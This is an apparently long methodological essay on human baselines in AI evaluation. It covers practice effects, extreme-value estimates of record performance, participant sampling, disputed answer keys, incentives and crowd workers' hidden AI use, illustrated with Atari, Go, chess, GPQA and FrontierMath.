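S.F. was a keen runner who learned to remember short groups of digits as running times. For instance, he coded 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for a mile. He later organised these groups into larger sets, but he never put more than a few digits into a single group. When the researchers switched from digits to letters after three months of practice, his span fell back to about six. His training had given him a method for remembering digits but had not raised his underlying memory limit.

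In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, two other adults, aged 19 and 23, who also started with average spans, learned to reproduce strings of 80 to 90 digits through a training programme based on Chase and Ericsson's theory of skilled memory. This makes it unlikely that S.F. succeeded only because he had a rare gift.

A tester who measured S.F. on his first day would have put the human limit on this task at about seven digits, which is too low by a factor of at least eleven. But the tester would have been roughly right about how many unrelated items S.F. could hold. Practice therefore matters more for claims about the best score people can reach than for claims about a basic capacity, provided the test can separate that capacity from learned methods.

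### Atari games: two hours against thirty-eight days

AI researchers made a comparison in 2015 in which the machine had most of the practice. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program called DQN to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. DQN received the screen image and the score, and learned by trial and error. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, give the formula for what researchers now call the human-normalised score:

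100 × (DQN's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random button-pressing counts as 0% and the human player as 100%. DQN scored above 75% in more than half the games, and Mnih and colleagues treated 75% as broadly comparable with human play.

The human was one professional games tester, who practiced each game for about two hours. DQN had the equivalent of about 38 days of continuous play on each game, roughly 450 times as much.

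The formula also makes a program's percentage depend on how good the tester was at each game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the tester's scores for 26 games and uses them as fixed reference points, eleven years later. In Pong, where the first player to reach 21 points wins, the tester won by an average of 14.6 points and random play lost by 20.7. A perfect 21–0 win therefore counts as 118%. In Boxing, the tester won by an average of 12.1 points and random play won by 0.1. A program that wins 100–0, the best possible result, gets about 830%. Both programs played perfectly, and much of the difference between their percentages comes from how well the tester played Boxing.

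Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the tester with the world record for each game. Records were available for 58 of the 61 games they used. On the old scale, where the tester's score is 100%, the median record was 4,400%. Rainbow, a successor to DQN, had a median of about 200% on that scale, but only 4.2% when the record was set as 100%. It beat the record in just two games. Toromanoff and colleagues then built an improved version of Rainbow and tested it under stricter rules with no time limit. In half the games, it got no more than about 3% of the way from random play to the record.

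The new scale isn't a fair comparison either. Record-holders may have played a game for years, and their score is from a single best performance, while the program's is an average over many games. Some records also took several hours of play, whereas earlier papers had usually stopped their programs after 30 minutes. So the records show that the tester was far below what humans can achieve, but not how a program compares with a person who has had the same practice.

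By 2020, programs had improved enough that DeepMind's Agent57 beat the tester in all 57 games of the usual set. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) adopts the record-based formula to count how many records a program has broken.

Some researchers have equalised the practice instead. The Atari 100K benchmark allows a program 100,000 decisions per game. Each decision lasts four frames at 60 frames a second, so the program plays for about 1 hour 51 minutes, close to the tester's two hours. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Weirui Ye and colleagues, 2021) reported a median of 109% of the tester's score under this limit. Unlike DQN's result, this supports the claim that a program can learn to play about as well as the tester in about the same playing time.

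Even so, the tester already had useful knowledge from ordinary life. Kumaran and Hassabis point out that people starting Breakout, in which a ball bounces off a paddle to knock out bricks, already know how a ball bounces off a wall. Toromanoff and colleagues add that players know to climb ladders and avoid skulls before doing so has affected their score. Two hours on the game is therefore an equal amount of practice only if we ignore the decades of experience that came before it.

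### Nested grammar: trained people, unprepared models

In research on language models, people have sometimes had the advantage. To understand the sentence "The nurses that the doctor near the beds praises are tired," a reader has to connect "praises" with "doctor", although "beds" is closer, and "are" with "nurses". Linguists call this structure recursive nesting because one clause sits inside another. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that language models did worse than chance on the hardest sentences of this kind, while people did better. The finding suggested that the models lacked an important part of human grammar.

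In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), DeepMind researcher Andrew Lampinen re-examined the comparison. The people had received instructions and training before the test, but the models had received only the test sentences. Lampinen therefore put a short prompt, containing much less than the people's training, before each sentence. Large models then consistently did better than the people had, and also handled sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. When he reanalysed the human data, he found that people might have done no better than chance on the difficult sentences at first.

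The results from prepared models and prepared people count against the claimed human advantage. The prompt may have taught the models the task, in which case the original result was right about what they could do unaided. But the training may equally have taught the people, and nobody took their improvement as evidence that they had lacked the grammar. These results don't show whether either group could do the task without preparation, though Lampinen's reanalysis suggests that the people might have failed too.

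### Matching practice, and what it costs

A tester who wants to say that one side is better should give both sides the same practice or report learning curves for both, showing how scores change with practice. Each comparison above used a single point from each curve, and comparing an early point on one curve with a late point on the other gives only weak evidence of which side is better. With both curves, readers can see which side learns faster, which is ahead at each stage and whether either is still improving. If human scores are still rising when the test ends, the last score isn't the human limit.

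Matching practice requires a common unit, and there may not be one. Trials are easy to count the same way for a chimpanzee and a student. Hours of Atari play are harder to compare, because a person brings so much knowledge from outside the game. A language model's relevant practice is in an enormous body of training text, and outsiders rarely know how many similar problems that text contained. Learning curves still help, because a tester can plot people's scores against hours of practice and a model's scores against the number of worked examples in its prompt, without having to equate an hour with a particular number of examples.

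Another option is to give everyone little practice, as Völter and colleagues did with their food search. This takes far less work, but it measures how well each side copes with something new, not how good either could become.

Matching a machine's practice in full is usually impossible. DQN had 38 days' worth of play on each of 49 games, which would take a tester working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, about 22 years. Even S.F.'s 230 hours of practice would be expensive to repeat with as many people as a normal baseline includes. Paying thirty people an assumed $20 an hour would cost $138,000 for one task. Many would drop out, and those who stayed would be unusually patient or unusually good at the task.

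Researchers on a limited budget can test a large group briefly, then train three or four of its members until their scores level off. The large group shows how beginners vary, and the trained few give a rough idea of how much the beginners' scores understate what people can do. If the trained members end up far ahead, the researchers should describe the large group's average as a beginners' score, and a machine that exceeds it as better than beginners.

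## Estimating the best human performance from a limited record

Training a few people until their scores level off shows how far those people can go, but somebody more gifted might go further. A tester estimating the human limit usually has scores from only a few dozen or a few hundred people, and the best score depends on how many people took the test. Statistical methods can extrapolate beyond that score, but only with assumptions that the tester can barely check against the data. People also keep finding better ways to do things, so someone may break even a record that has stood for decades.

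### The best of a hundred and the best of a million

Suppose test scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). No exact formula gives the average top score for groups of a given size, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares several ways of computing it. The last column below applies the results to an invented test with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5.

| People tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score on the invented test |
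|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 77.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 82.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 86.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 94.3 |

The best score keeps rising as more people take the test, but more and more slowly. Hjort (2026), in *Anyone for chess?*, gives a simple approximation for large groups. If *m* is the mean, *s* the standard deviation and *n* the number of people, the expected maximum is roughly

*m* + *s*√(2 ln *n*)

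The approximation is too high for small groups (it gives 3.0 standard deviations for 100 people, when the correct figure is 2.5), but it shows why the expected best performance rises so slowly as the group gets larger.

Suppose a machine scores 88 on this test, more than five points above the expected best of 100 people. That is 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and about one person in 6,300 does better. A random group of 100 therefore has less than a 2% chance of including anyone who could beat the machine. Among a million people, about 160 could beat it, and the best of them would probably win by around six points. A tester with 100 participants could truthfully report that the machine outscored all of them, but readers would be wrong to conclude that no one could beat it.

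A single observed maximum is also noisy. Grossmann calculates that the best of 1,000 people will fall between 2.68 and 4.05 standard deviations above the mean in 95% of cases. On the invented test, that range is 83.4 to 90.3, so a machine that beats the best of one group of 1,000 could lose to the best of another. This is why Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, hesitate to use a sample's maximum as a standard.

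The calculation assumes that people's scores are independent. If the scores are correlated, for example because people had the same teacher, Hjort's formula multiplies the second term by √(1 − ρ), where ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two people's scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of 100 falls from 2.5 standard deviations above the mean to about 1.8. A hundred students from one course therefore reveal less about the top of the population than a hundred strangers.

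Hjort also stresses that a group's spread often matters more than its size. Suppose two groups have the same mean but standard deviations of 15 and 16. If the more varied group has a million members, the other needs more than five million to produce an equally good best score. A tester who knows a population's size but has only a rough idea of its spread therefore can't say much about its best member.

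### How participation affects the best chess players

Chess has an unusually good record of how many people play and how well. *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues, 2009) used the German federation's list of 113,386 men and 7,013 women to estimate how much of the gap between the country's best male and female players comes from the number of players. Bilalić and colleagues assumed that both groups' ratings came from the same normal curve, and calculated the expected ratings of the top hundred players in a group of each size. On average, the men should have been 341 points ahead of the women at the same rank. They were actually 353 points ahead, so the difference in numbers accounted for about 96% of the gap.

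The same effect makes "better than the best human" a much stricter standard in some fields than in others. A machine that beats the champion of a puzzle game with 200 players has passed an easier test than one that beats the world chess champion, even if talent is equally common among the people who take up each game.

*Scientific Explanations of the Performance Gender Gap in Chess and Science* (Brancaccio and Gobet, 2023) describes an objection to the 96% figure that Knapp published in 2010. The normal curve implied that the strongest German player should be rated about 3010, but no player in Germany was above 2700. This is a large error, because under the usual rating formula a player rated 300 points above an opponent can expect to score about 85%. Knapp used a method based on players' positions in the ranking and found that participation explained about 66% of the gap. Blanch later applied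 that method to 24 countries, with results ranging from 53% in Russia to 88% in Slovakia.

The curve gives ratings that are too high for both the top men and the top women, so the error partly cancels when the two groups are compared, but the full error remains in an estimate of how good the best player can be. The curve describes ordinary players reasonably well, but its rating for the best player was off by more than 300 points.

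A curve fitted only to strong players can fail in the same way. Hjort took the 15,424 active players with an international rating of at least 2100 in January 2026 and fitted a more flexible curve to the men's and women's ratings. The curve fits closely over almost the whole range. But the estimates for men imply about a dozen players rated above 2840, while the top player, Magnus Carlsen, was rated exactly 2840. Because almost all the players are below the top few, a curve can fit the data very well overall and still be wrong about the best.

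Hjort concludes that the gap at the top is due more to greater variation among men than to their greater number. The data don't quite establish this. When a list leaves out everyone below 2100, a group with a lower average also tends to look less varied, because fewer of its members are far above the cut-off.

### Extrapolating to an endpoint

A normal curve has no upper limit, so on the invented test it gives an expected best score of about 102 out of 100 among ten billion people. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually high or low values, avoids this problem by modelling only the top of the distribution.

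Its central theorem concerns the maximum of a large number of independent scores. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, settles down as the group grows, it must take one of three forms. A single formula covers all three:

*G*(*x*) = exp{−[1 + ξ(*x* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Here *G*(*x*) is the probability that the best score in a group is no higher than *x*. The numbers μ (mu) and σ (sigma) set the position and spread of the best scores, and are not the mean and standard deviation of everyone's scores. The shape parameter ξ (xi) describes how quickly scores thin out towards the top. If ξ is zero, as it is for the normal curve, there is no upper limit, but very high scores soon become extremely rare. If ξ is positive, there is no limit either, and very high scores are more common. If ξ is negative, the scores have a finite endpoint. The formula holds only while the part in square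 brackets is positive, and that part reaches zero when

*x* = μ − σ/ξ

If the winning scores in an annual contest have μ = 100 and σ = 5, the endpoint is 100 + 5/0.25 = 120 when ξ is −0.25 and 100 + 5/0.05 = 200 when ξ is −0.05.

These two values of ξ imply very different ceilings but almost the same winning scores. In both cases the winner scores more than about 102 in half of all years. Once in ten years, the winner exceeds about 109 if ξ is −0.25 and about 111 if it is −0.05. Thirty years of results would hardly be enough to tell which value is right, even though the best contestants are close to the limit if ξ is −0.25 and barely halfway there if it is −0.05. If the margin of error for ξ includes zero, the results are also compatible with there being no limit.

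### The fastest possible 100 metres

Athletics is one of the few fields with enough data to attempt such an estimate. In *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, Einmahl and He (2025) collected athletes' best times for each year from 1991 to 2023, up to five per athlete, for a total of 25,244 times from 5,618 men and 11,654 from 2,528 women. They converted the times into speeds and fitted the extreme-value model to roughly the fastest 5%.

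For men, the estimated shape parameter was about −0.20 and the estimated endpoint was 37.72 km/h, or 9.54 seconds. When Einmahl and He varied the share of results between 3% and 7%, the median estimate was 9.56 seconds. Usain Bolt's 2009 world record is 9.58. They describe 9.56 as a limit that somebody might well beat. Their more cautious figure is 9.49 seconds, a lower bound on the true limit with 95% confidence. For women, the estimate is 10.34 seconds and the cautious figure is 10.20, compared with Florence Griffith Joyner's 1988 record of 10.49.

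The model treats athletes as independent of each other, and each athlete's annual bests as independent draws from one unchanging distribution, although athletes age, get injured and change coaches. It also assumes that ξ is negative, meaning that a limit exists, so it can estimate the limit but can't test whether there is one. That assumption is reasonable for sprinting, since nobody can run infinitely fast. Einmahl and He estimate only what somebody could run now, "under the current conditions".

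Earlier estimates by the same method were quite different. In a news release, Tilburg University announced that the 100 metres could be run in 9.29 seconds, based on work by Einmahl and Jan Magnus. The fastest time in their data was 9.78. *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory*, which uses times up to June 2008, put the limit at 9.51. Between the first estimate and the latest, the fastest time on record fell by 0.20 seconds and the estimated limit rose by 0.27, so the estimated room for improvement shrank from about half a second to almost nothing. The limit rose partly because Einmahl and He had more than twenty times as many men's results as the first study and used a method that allows for differences between athletes.

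Better equipment can change the limit itself. In *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory*, Einmahl and Magnus look for the best possible result in each of 28 events "given today's state of the art". *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) uses extreme-value theory to estimate how a new generation of running shoes affected the fastest times. An endpoint calculated from races in the old shoes therefore applies only to runners wearing them.

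Most AI benchmarks offer much worse data than sprinting does. Perhaps fifty people have taken the test, once each, with little practice. The test also has a maximum score, so if several people come close to 100%, an extreme-value model will tend to put the endpoint near 100%. That endpoint reflects the test's scoring limit and doesn't show how well people could do on harder questions of the same kind.

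### Sixty-six flat years in Go

Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory, has professional records going back many decades. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and by 2017 several programs were stronger than any person. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined what happened to human play by scoring more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

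KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, evaluated the players' moves. For each position, it chose the best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the player's actual move. If the program's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the player's move scored 100 − 3 = 97.

From 1950 to 2016, the quality of the moves hardly changed, after allowing for differences between players. Then it rose sharply. Shin and colleagues counted a move as novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence that no earlier recorded game contained. After the strong programs arrived, these novel moves improved by about 1.1 points on average, and all other moves by about 0.6 points. Novel moves were about 0.6 points worse than other moves before 2016, but only about 0.1 points worse afterwards.

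The players could simply have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways. When they left out the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the rest still showed an improvement. They also found an improvement in moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 about 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line. Memorised sequences can't explain all of this, although players may have memorised general patterns that apply in many positions.

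The study compares the years before and after 2016 without a control group, so other changes in professional Go may have contributed. KataGo belongs to the same family of programs that professionals now study, and it might favour moves in its own style. But it is hard to think of another cause for such a sudden rise after 66 years.

A plateau in human performance is weak evidence of a ceiling, even when it lasts for decades and the people concerned have strong reasons to improve. In 2015, the quality of professional Go players' moves had barely changed since 1950, although they made their living from the game and many had trained since childhood. An analyst could have made a good case that professional Go had reached its limit, but the plateau reflected how far people could get with the teachers they had.

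### World champions learning from AlphaZero

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether the very best chess players could still learn. The researchers studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that corresponded to chess ideas. They kept an idea only if they could teach it to another program and it contained something absent from human games. They then picked positions in which AlphaZero's move illustrated the idea.

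Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried positions they had not seen. Each worked on 36 to 48 positions in total. All four scored higher on the final positions than on the first ones, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

The smallest of these gains is weak evidence of improvement. If the puzzles were divided evenly among the three stages, each stage had 12 to 16, so a gain of 6 points could be a single puzzle. No comparison group solved the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to the task or from easier positions at the end. The later version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), calls the experiment preliminary and a proof of concept. The experiment makes it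 plausible that even the best players on record had not learned everything people can learn about chess, but it doesn't show that the participants went on to play stronger games.

### When unaided skill declines

Exposure to AI can also make people worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without the system found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 examinations.

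This observational study of 1,443 patients examined different people in each period, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the fall. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom had access to a chatbot based on GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Those students did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems, but 17% worse on a later exam without the chatbot. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm.

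How people use AI seems to matter a great deal. The Go players studied a program's moves and then had to find their own during a game, whereas the students with the plain chatbot could copy its answers. The findings on the Polish doctors and Turkish students matter for human baselines, but they don't show the best human performance, since a doctor who has lost some skill might recover it with practice. If a tester recruits people who have used AI for a task every day and tests them without it, they may score lower than equally able people tested five years earlier. A machine could then move from below human level to above it because the people had got worse.

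### Claims about limits that hold up

A dated record, such as the highest international chess rating of 2840 in January 2026, remains true even if someone later beats it. A useful record also includes roughly how many people had tried and under what conditions, because the best score among 100 volunteers and the best among a million competitors support very different claims about what people can do.

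Percentiles are more stable than maxima. In a normal distribution, the 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean whether a tester recruits 100 people or 100,000. Recruiting more people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't systematically raise it.

When a machine beats everyone in a random sample, testers can estimate an upper limit on the share of the population that could beat it, without assuming that ability follows a bell curve. If 3% of the population could beat the machine, the chance that a random sample of 100 people would include none of them is 0.97^100, or just under 5%. A tester whose machine beats all 100 can therefore say with about 95% confidence that no more than 3% of the population would beat it. In a country with 50 million adults, 1.5 million people could still be better than the machine. In general, the limit is about 3/*n* for a sample of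 *n* people, so the machine would have to beat about three million people to show that fewer than one person in a million could win. The calculation also requires a random sample, and groups of volunteers are seldom random.

Some tasks have provable limits. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so no human can beat a perfect checkers program. In 2010 a group of researchers showed that any position of the Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and that some positions need all 20. These limits apply equally to people and machines. They are useful for estimating the best human performance when people can get close to them, as in checkers, but are little help when they are far beyond anyone's reach.

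Physical limits need more care, because they often rest on measurements of people. Athletics officials call a false start if a sprinter moves within 0.1 seconds of the starting gun, because they assume nobody can react that fast. At the 2022 world championships, they disqualified the American hurdler Devon Allen for a reaction time of 0.099 seconds. But Matthew Pain and Angela Hibbs had already reported in *Sprint starts and the minimum auditory reaction time* (2007) that the physiological part of such a reaction can take less than 0.085 seconds.

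## Which people supply the baseline

Most benchmark makers want one number to represent people in general, and few seek out the best performers to get it. They use a group they can find, pay and supervise. They usually decide who qualifies, recruit participants through a website, a university or a professional network, give them some or all of the questions, discard answers that look careless or dishonest, and average the rest. A different decision at any step changes the number, and sometimes the conclusion about how the AI compares with people.

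In the position paper *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) examined 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They used the literature on measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline, then applied it to each study. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably. Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, name some of the faults: small or convenience samples, different sets of questions for people and models, and no reporting of uncertainty.

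Human baselines often come from small samples, so their averages are uncertain. If 30 people average 70 points with a standard deviation of 15, their population's average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 76. A machine that scores 74 has beaten the sample's average but may not have beaten the population's. Readers can use a checklist to see whether a study left out this range, but not to judge whether 30 graduate students were the right people to test.

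### When people reject the official answer

A human score also depends on the answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) tested people on nine benchmarks with a single correct answer to every question, though they cover matters of judgement such as irony, dark humour, morality and other people's beliefs. They picked 30 questions at random from each benchmark and recruited 117 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each question received about ten responses. Participants moved a slider to show how far they agreed with an answer, and a response counted as correct if it leaned towards the official answer.

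On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. Agreement was highest on simple ethical questions (88%) and on a test of reasoning about beliefs (82%). It fell to 53% on ambiguous social stories with four possible answers, and to 45% on judging whether a comment was supportive. Guessing would give about 33% on the supportiveness task, because Ying and colleagues sorted the slider positions into three categories, but they describe the 45% as below the 50% expected from guessing.

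Many of the disagreements between participants and the official answers look reasonable. Participants rated the comment "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average, but its official label is "unsupportive". Another question describes Jan, who searched the house because she was scared there might be a robber, and asks why she did it. The official answer is that she was afraid of criminals. Most participants also thought the other two options, that she did it to be safe or to be secure, were very likely.

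A human score of 70% on such a test can therefore come from different patterns of answers. If 70% of people choose the official answer on each question, a majority vote would score 100%, and the key matches the usual human judgement. If everyone chooses the official answer on 70% of the questions and rejects it on the others, a majority vote would score only 70%, and the key is probably wrong on those others. A model that scored 95% would look superhuman in both cases, but in the second it would mostly be better than people at predicting what the benchmark's makers had written down. Telling the two cases apart requires people's answers to individual questions.

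Ying and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks about subjective matters, so their 70% says little about tests of mathematics or programming.

### Whoever is easy to reach

Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers often take their human scores from graduate students, collaborators or online workers because they are easy to recruit. Psychologists call the resulting bias WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. People from such societies are a small part of humanity but make up most of the participants in psychology experiments.

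An open invitation on a large platform can still produce an unrepresentative sample. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada in July 2026, without setting quotas. British workers made up 71% of the participants but only about 32% of the platform's active workers in the three countries. Within each country, the sample resembled the active workers on most demographic measures, but it included too few people with under 100 approved studies. A baseline collected this way would come largely from practised test-takers.

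"Crowd workers" can also mean different groups of people. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark about when to follow a rule and when to depart from it, used workers aged 23 or over with job experience, excluded students and full-time homemakers, and had seven people judge each of 1,200 scenarios. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 424 Prolific workers from a pool the platform had already screened for experience in testing AI. They spent an average of three minutes on each question. Both studies dropped people who failed attention checks, which are questions with an obvious or prescribed answer. Dropping them makes sense if the aim is to measure what people can do when they try, but the average then describes only attentive people, while a model's careless errors normally stay in its score.

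### Experts and skilled outsiders

David Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA in 2023 as a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Its makers tested two groups of highly educated people, and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the results. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the question's field got 65% right, or 74% after allowing for mistakes they later recognised. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Random guessing would get 25%. A model that scored 50% would be 16 points above the outsiders and 15 points below the specialists.

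Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. A question could enter the set because an expert made a lucky guess, while one that an expert missed through a slip tended to be left out. This selection makes the experts look better than they are and the outsiders look worse, so the checkers' own answers can't provide a fair baseline for Diamond.

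A fair comparison required new people to answer the Diamond questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company recruited experts with PhDs and that its o1 model outscored them. The experts scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%, according to a press report quoted by Human Progress. The 78% came from a majority vote over 64 attempts at each question, but o1 did almost as well with a single attempt, averaging 77.3%.

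The overall averages hide a large difference between subjects. With one attempt, o1 scored about 93% in physics, 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry. The text of the announcement doesn't include the number of experts or their scores in each subject, so o1 could have beaten the physicists easily and lost to the chemists. OpenAI cautioned that o1 was not in all respects more capable than someone with a PhD.

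By September 2026, the choice between these groups no longer affected the verdict. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top score of 95%, and Vals AI has retired the test as saturated. The choice matters most when a machine's score falls between the groups' scores.

Other comparisons use the best person instead of an average. At the extreme, the baseline is a world record, as with Atari games, but it can also be the best of a few paid experts. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used the best of a few experts in *TasteVal*, which has eight machine-learning research problems that test how well someone designs experiments and interprets the results. They recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and took the best attempt at each problem as the baseline. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of three people is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the average expert. This is a stricter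 standard than the mean used for GPQA, but far below the level of the best researchers in the field.

Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 beat this baseline. To reach the same score, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time for their experiments as the model did (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison favoured the experts, because their result was the best human attempt and the model's was an average over repeated runs. Cost helps explain why so few experts took part. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary and computing, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. If each expert made one attempt, the human attempts cost about $219,000 in total.

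### One team or all the teams

Specialists often work together, and a group can know more than any of its members. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to allow for this with FrontierMath, its benchmark of problems that range from upper-undergraduate level to some that Fields Medal winners find hard. In March 2025, Epoch AI held a contest in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to its *FrontierMath competition*, mathematicians volunteered and the organisers reserved the right to select among them.

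Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition between about forty people. Some were exceptional undergraduates, and others were specialists who had a PhD or were studying for one. Eight teams of four or five had 4.5 hours to attempt 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but not consult outsiders or use generative AI. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and everyone else received $150. Epoch AI dropped another problem because a participant had written it.

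The teams solved between three and six problems each, an average of 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best available model on the benchmark, beat that average by solving five, or 22%. But the teams together solved eight different problems, for a pooled score of 35%.

Epoch AI considers the 19% too low, because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects covered. It considers the pooled 35% too high, because the teams together had eight tries at each problem and the model had one. Pooling also credits people with a correct answer even if the other seven teams gave different ones, whereas forty people working together would have to recognise which answer was right. Epoch AI settled on 20–30% for human performance in the contest.

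Epoch AI then tried to estimate how people would do on the whole FrontierMath benchmark. Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of the benchmark, so Epoch AI recalculated the scores using the benchmark's mix of difficulty levels.

| Mix of problems | Average team | o4-mini | All teams pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the contest | 19% | 22% | 35% |
| Adjusted to the full benchmark | about 30% | about 37% | 52% |

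In both rows the model falls between the average team and the pooled teams. Epoch AI suggested 30–50% as the most informative human baseline for the full benchmark. The model scored 19% on that benchmark, well below people on this comparison. But the same adjustment predicts 37% for the model, nearly double its actual score, which suggests that the easier contest problems were easier than similarly graded ones in the full set. If so, the adjustment inflates the human scores too. Epoch AI notes the discrepancy and doubts the adjustment is any good.

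With so few problems, the scores are also imprecise. If the 23 problems were a random sample of similar ones, five correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate from about 10% to 42%. Since nobody worked alone, the contest doesn't show how much a team gains over its best member.

### Effort and time

The FrontierMath teams were short of time. A team that worked on every problem together would have had less than twelve minutes for each, while a team of five that divided them up could give each one almost an hour of one person's attention. Participants who answered a survey afterwards spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, and o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes on each. Epoch AI thinks people would have done substantially better with more time, so its result applies to teams with one afternoon.

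Pay affects how hard people try. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of studies in which people make decisions with AI, found that many papers mention only a flat payment with no bonus. A participant on a flat fee earns more per hour by answering quickly than by answering well. Suppose a fifth of the participants click at random on a four-option test and the rest score 80%. The average falls to 69%, and a machine that scores 75% appears better than people.

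Bonuses reduce this problem but can introduce others. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR estimated how long tasks take skilled professionals, using earlier tests in which people earned bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing faster than others. Reviewers could check screen recordings for cheating. METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, dropping failures, attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools, and attempts at tasks it wasn't using. It then averaged the successful times using the geometric mean.

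Leaving out failed attempts tends to make tasks look shorter. Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in an hour, another in four, and the third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the two successful times is two hours, although the task would have taken the third person more than eight. That average describes people who are able to do the task, not everyone who met the recruiters' requirements.

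### Hidden use of AI

Some participants ask a chatbot for the answers. Sehgal and colleagues measured this by matching ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers to records of the workers' 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of their submissions. The 5% of workers who used it most accounted for 64% of the cases. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT in studies that were longer or better paid.

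Workers had little to lose by using ChatGPT, since researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the submissions made with its help. They approved all 60 submissions where the instructions were known to forbid AI and a payment decision had been made.

The 1% figure may be too low, because most of these workers also used other AI services. But it may be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. AI use can be far more common on other platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same survey to about 50 people on Prolific and about 50 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use in under 10% of cases on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The exact rates are uncertain because they relied on signs such as pasted text, but the difference is too large for that uncertainty to explain. When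 they asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign of it.

When participants use AI, the average score changes by the share of answers that come from AI multiplied by the gap between the AI's score and the score people would have got themselves. If people would score 70% and the AI 95%, AI use in 1% of answers raises the baseline by a quarter of a point, and AI use in 80% of answers raises it by 20 points. The highest observed score is much easier to distort. On a test where models outperform people, one cheat among a hundred honest participants may well get the highest score, and an AI's result is then recorded as the best human one. Long, well-paid tests are most at risk, and expert baselines are often both.

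### People working with an AI assistant

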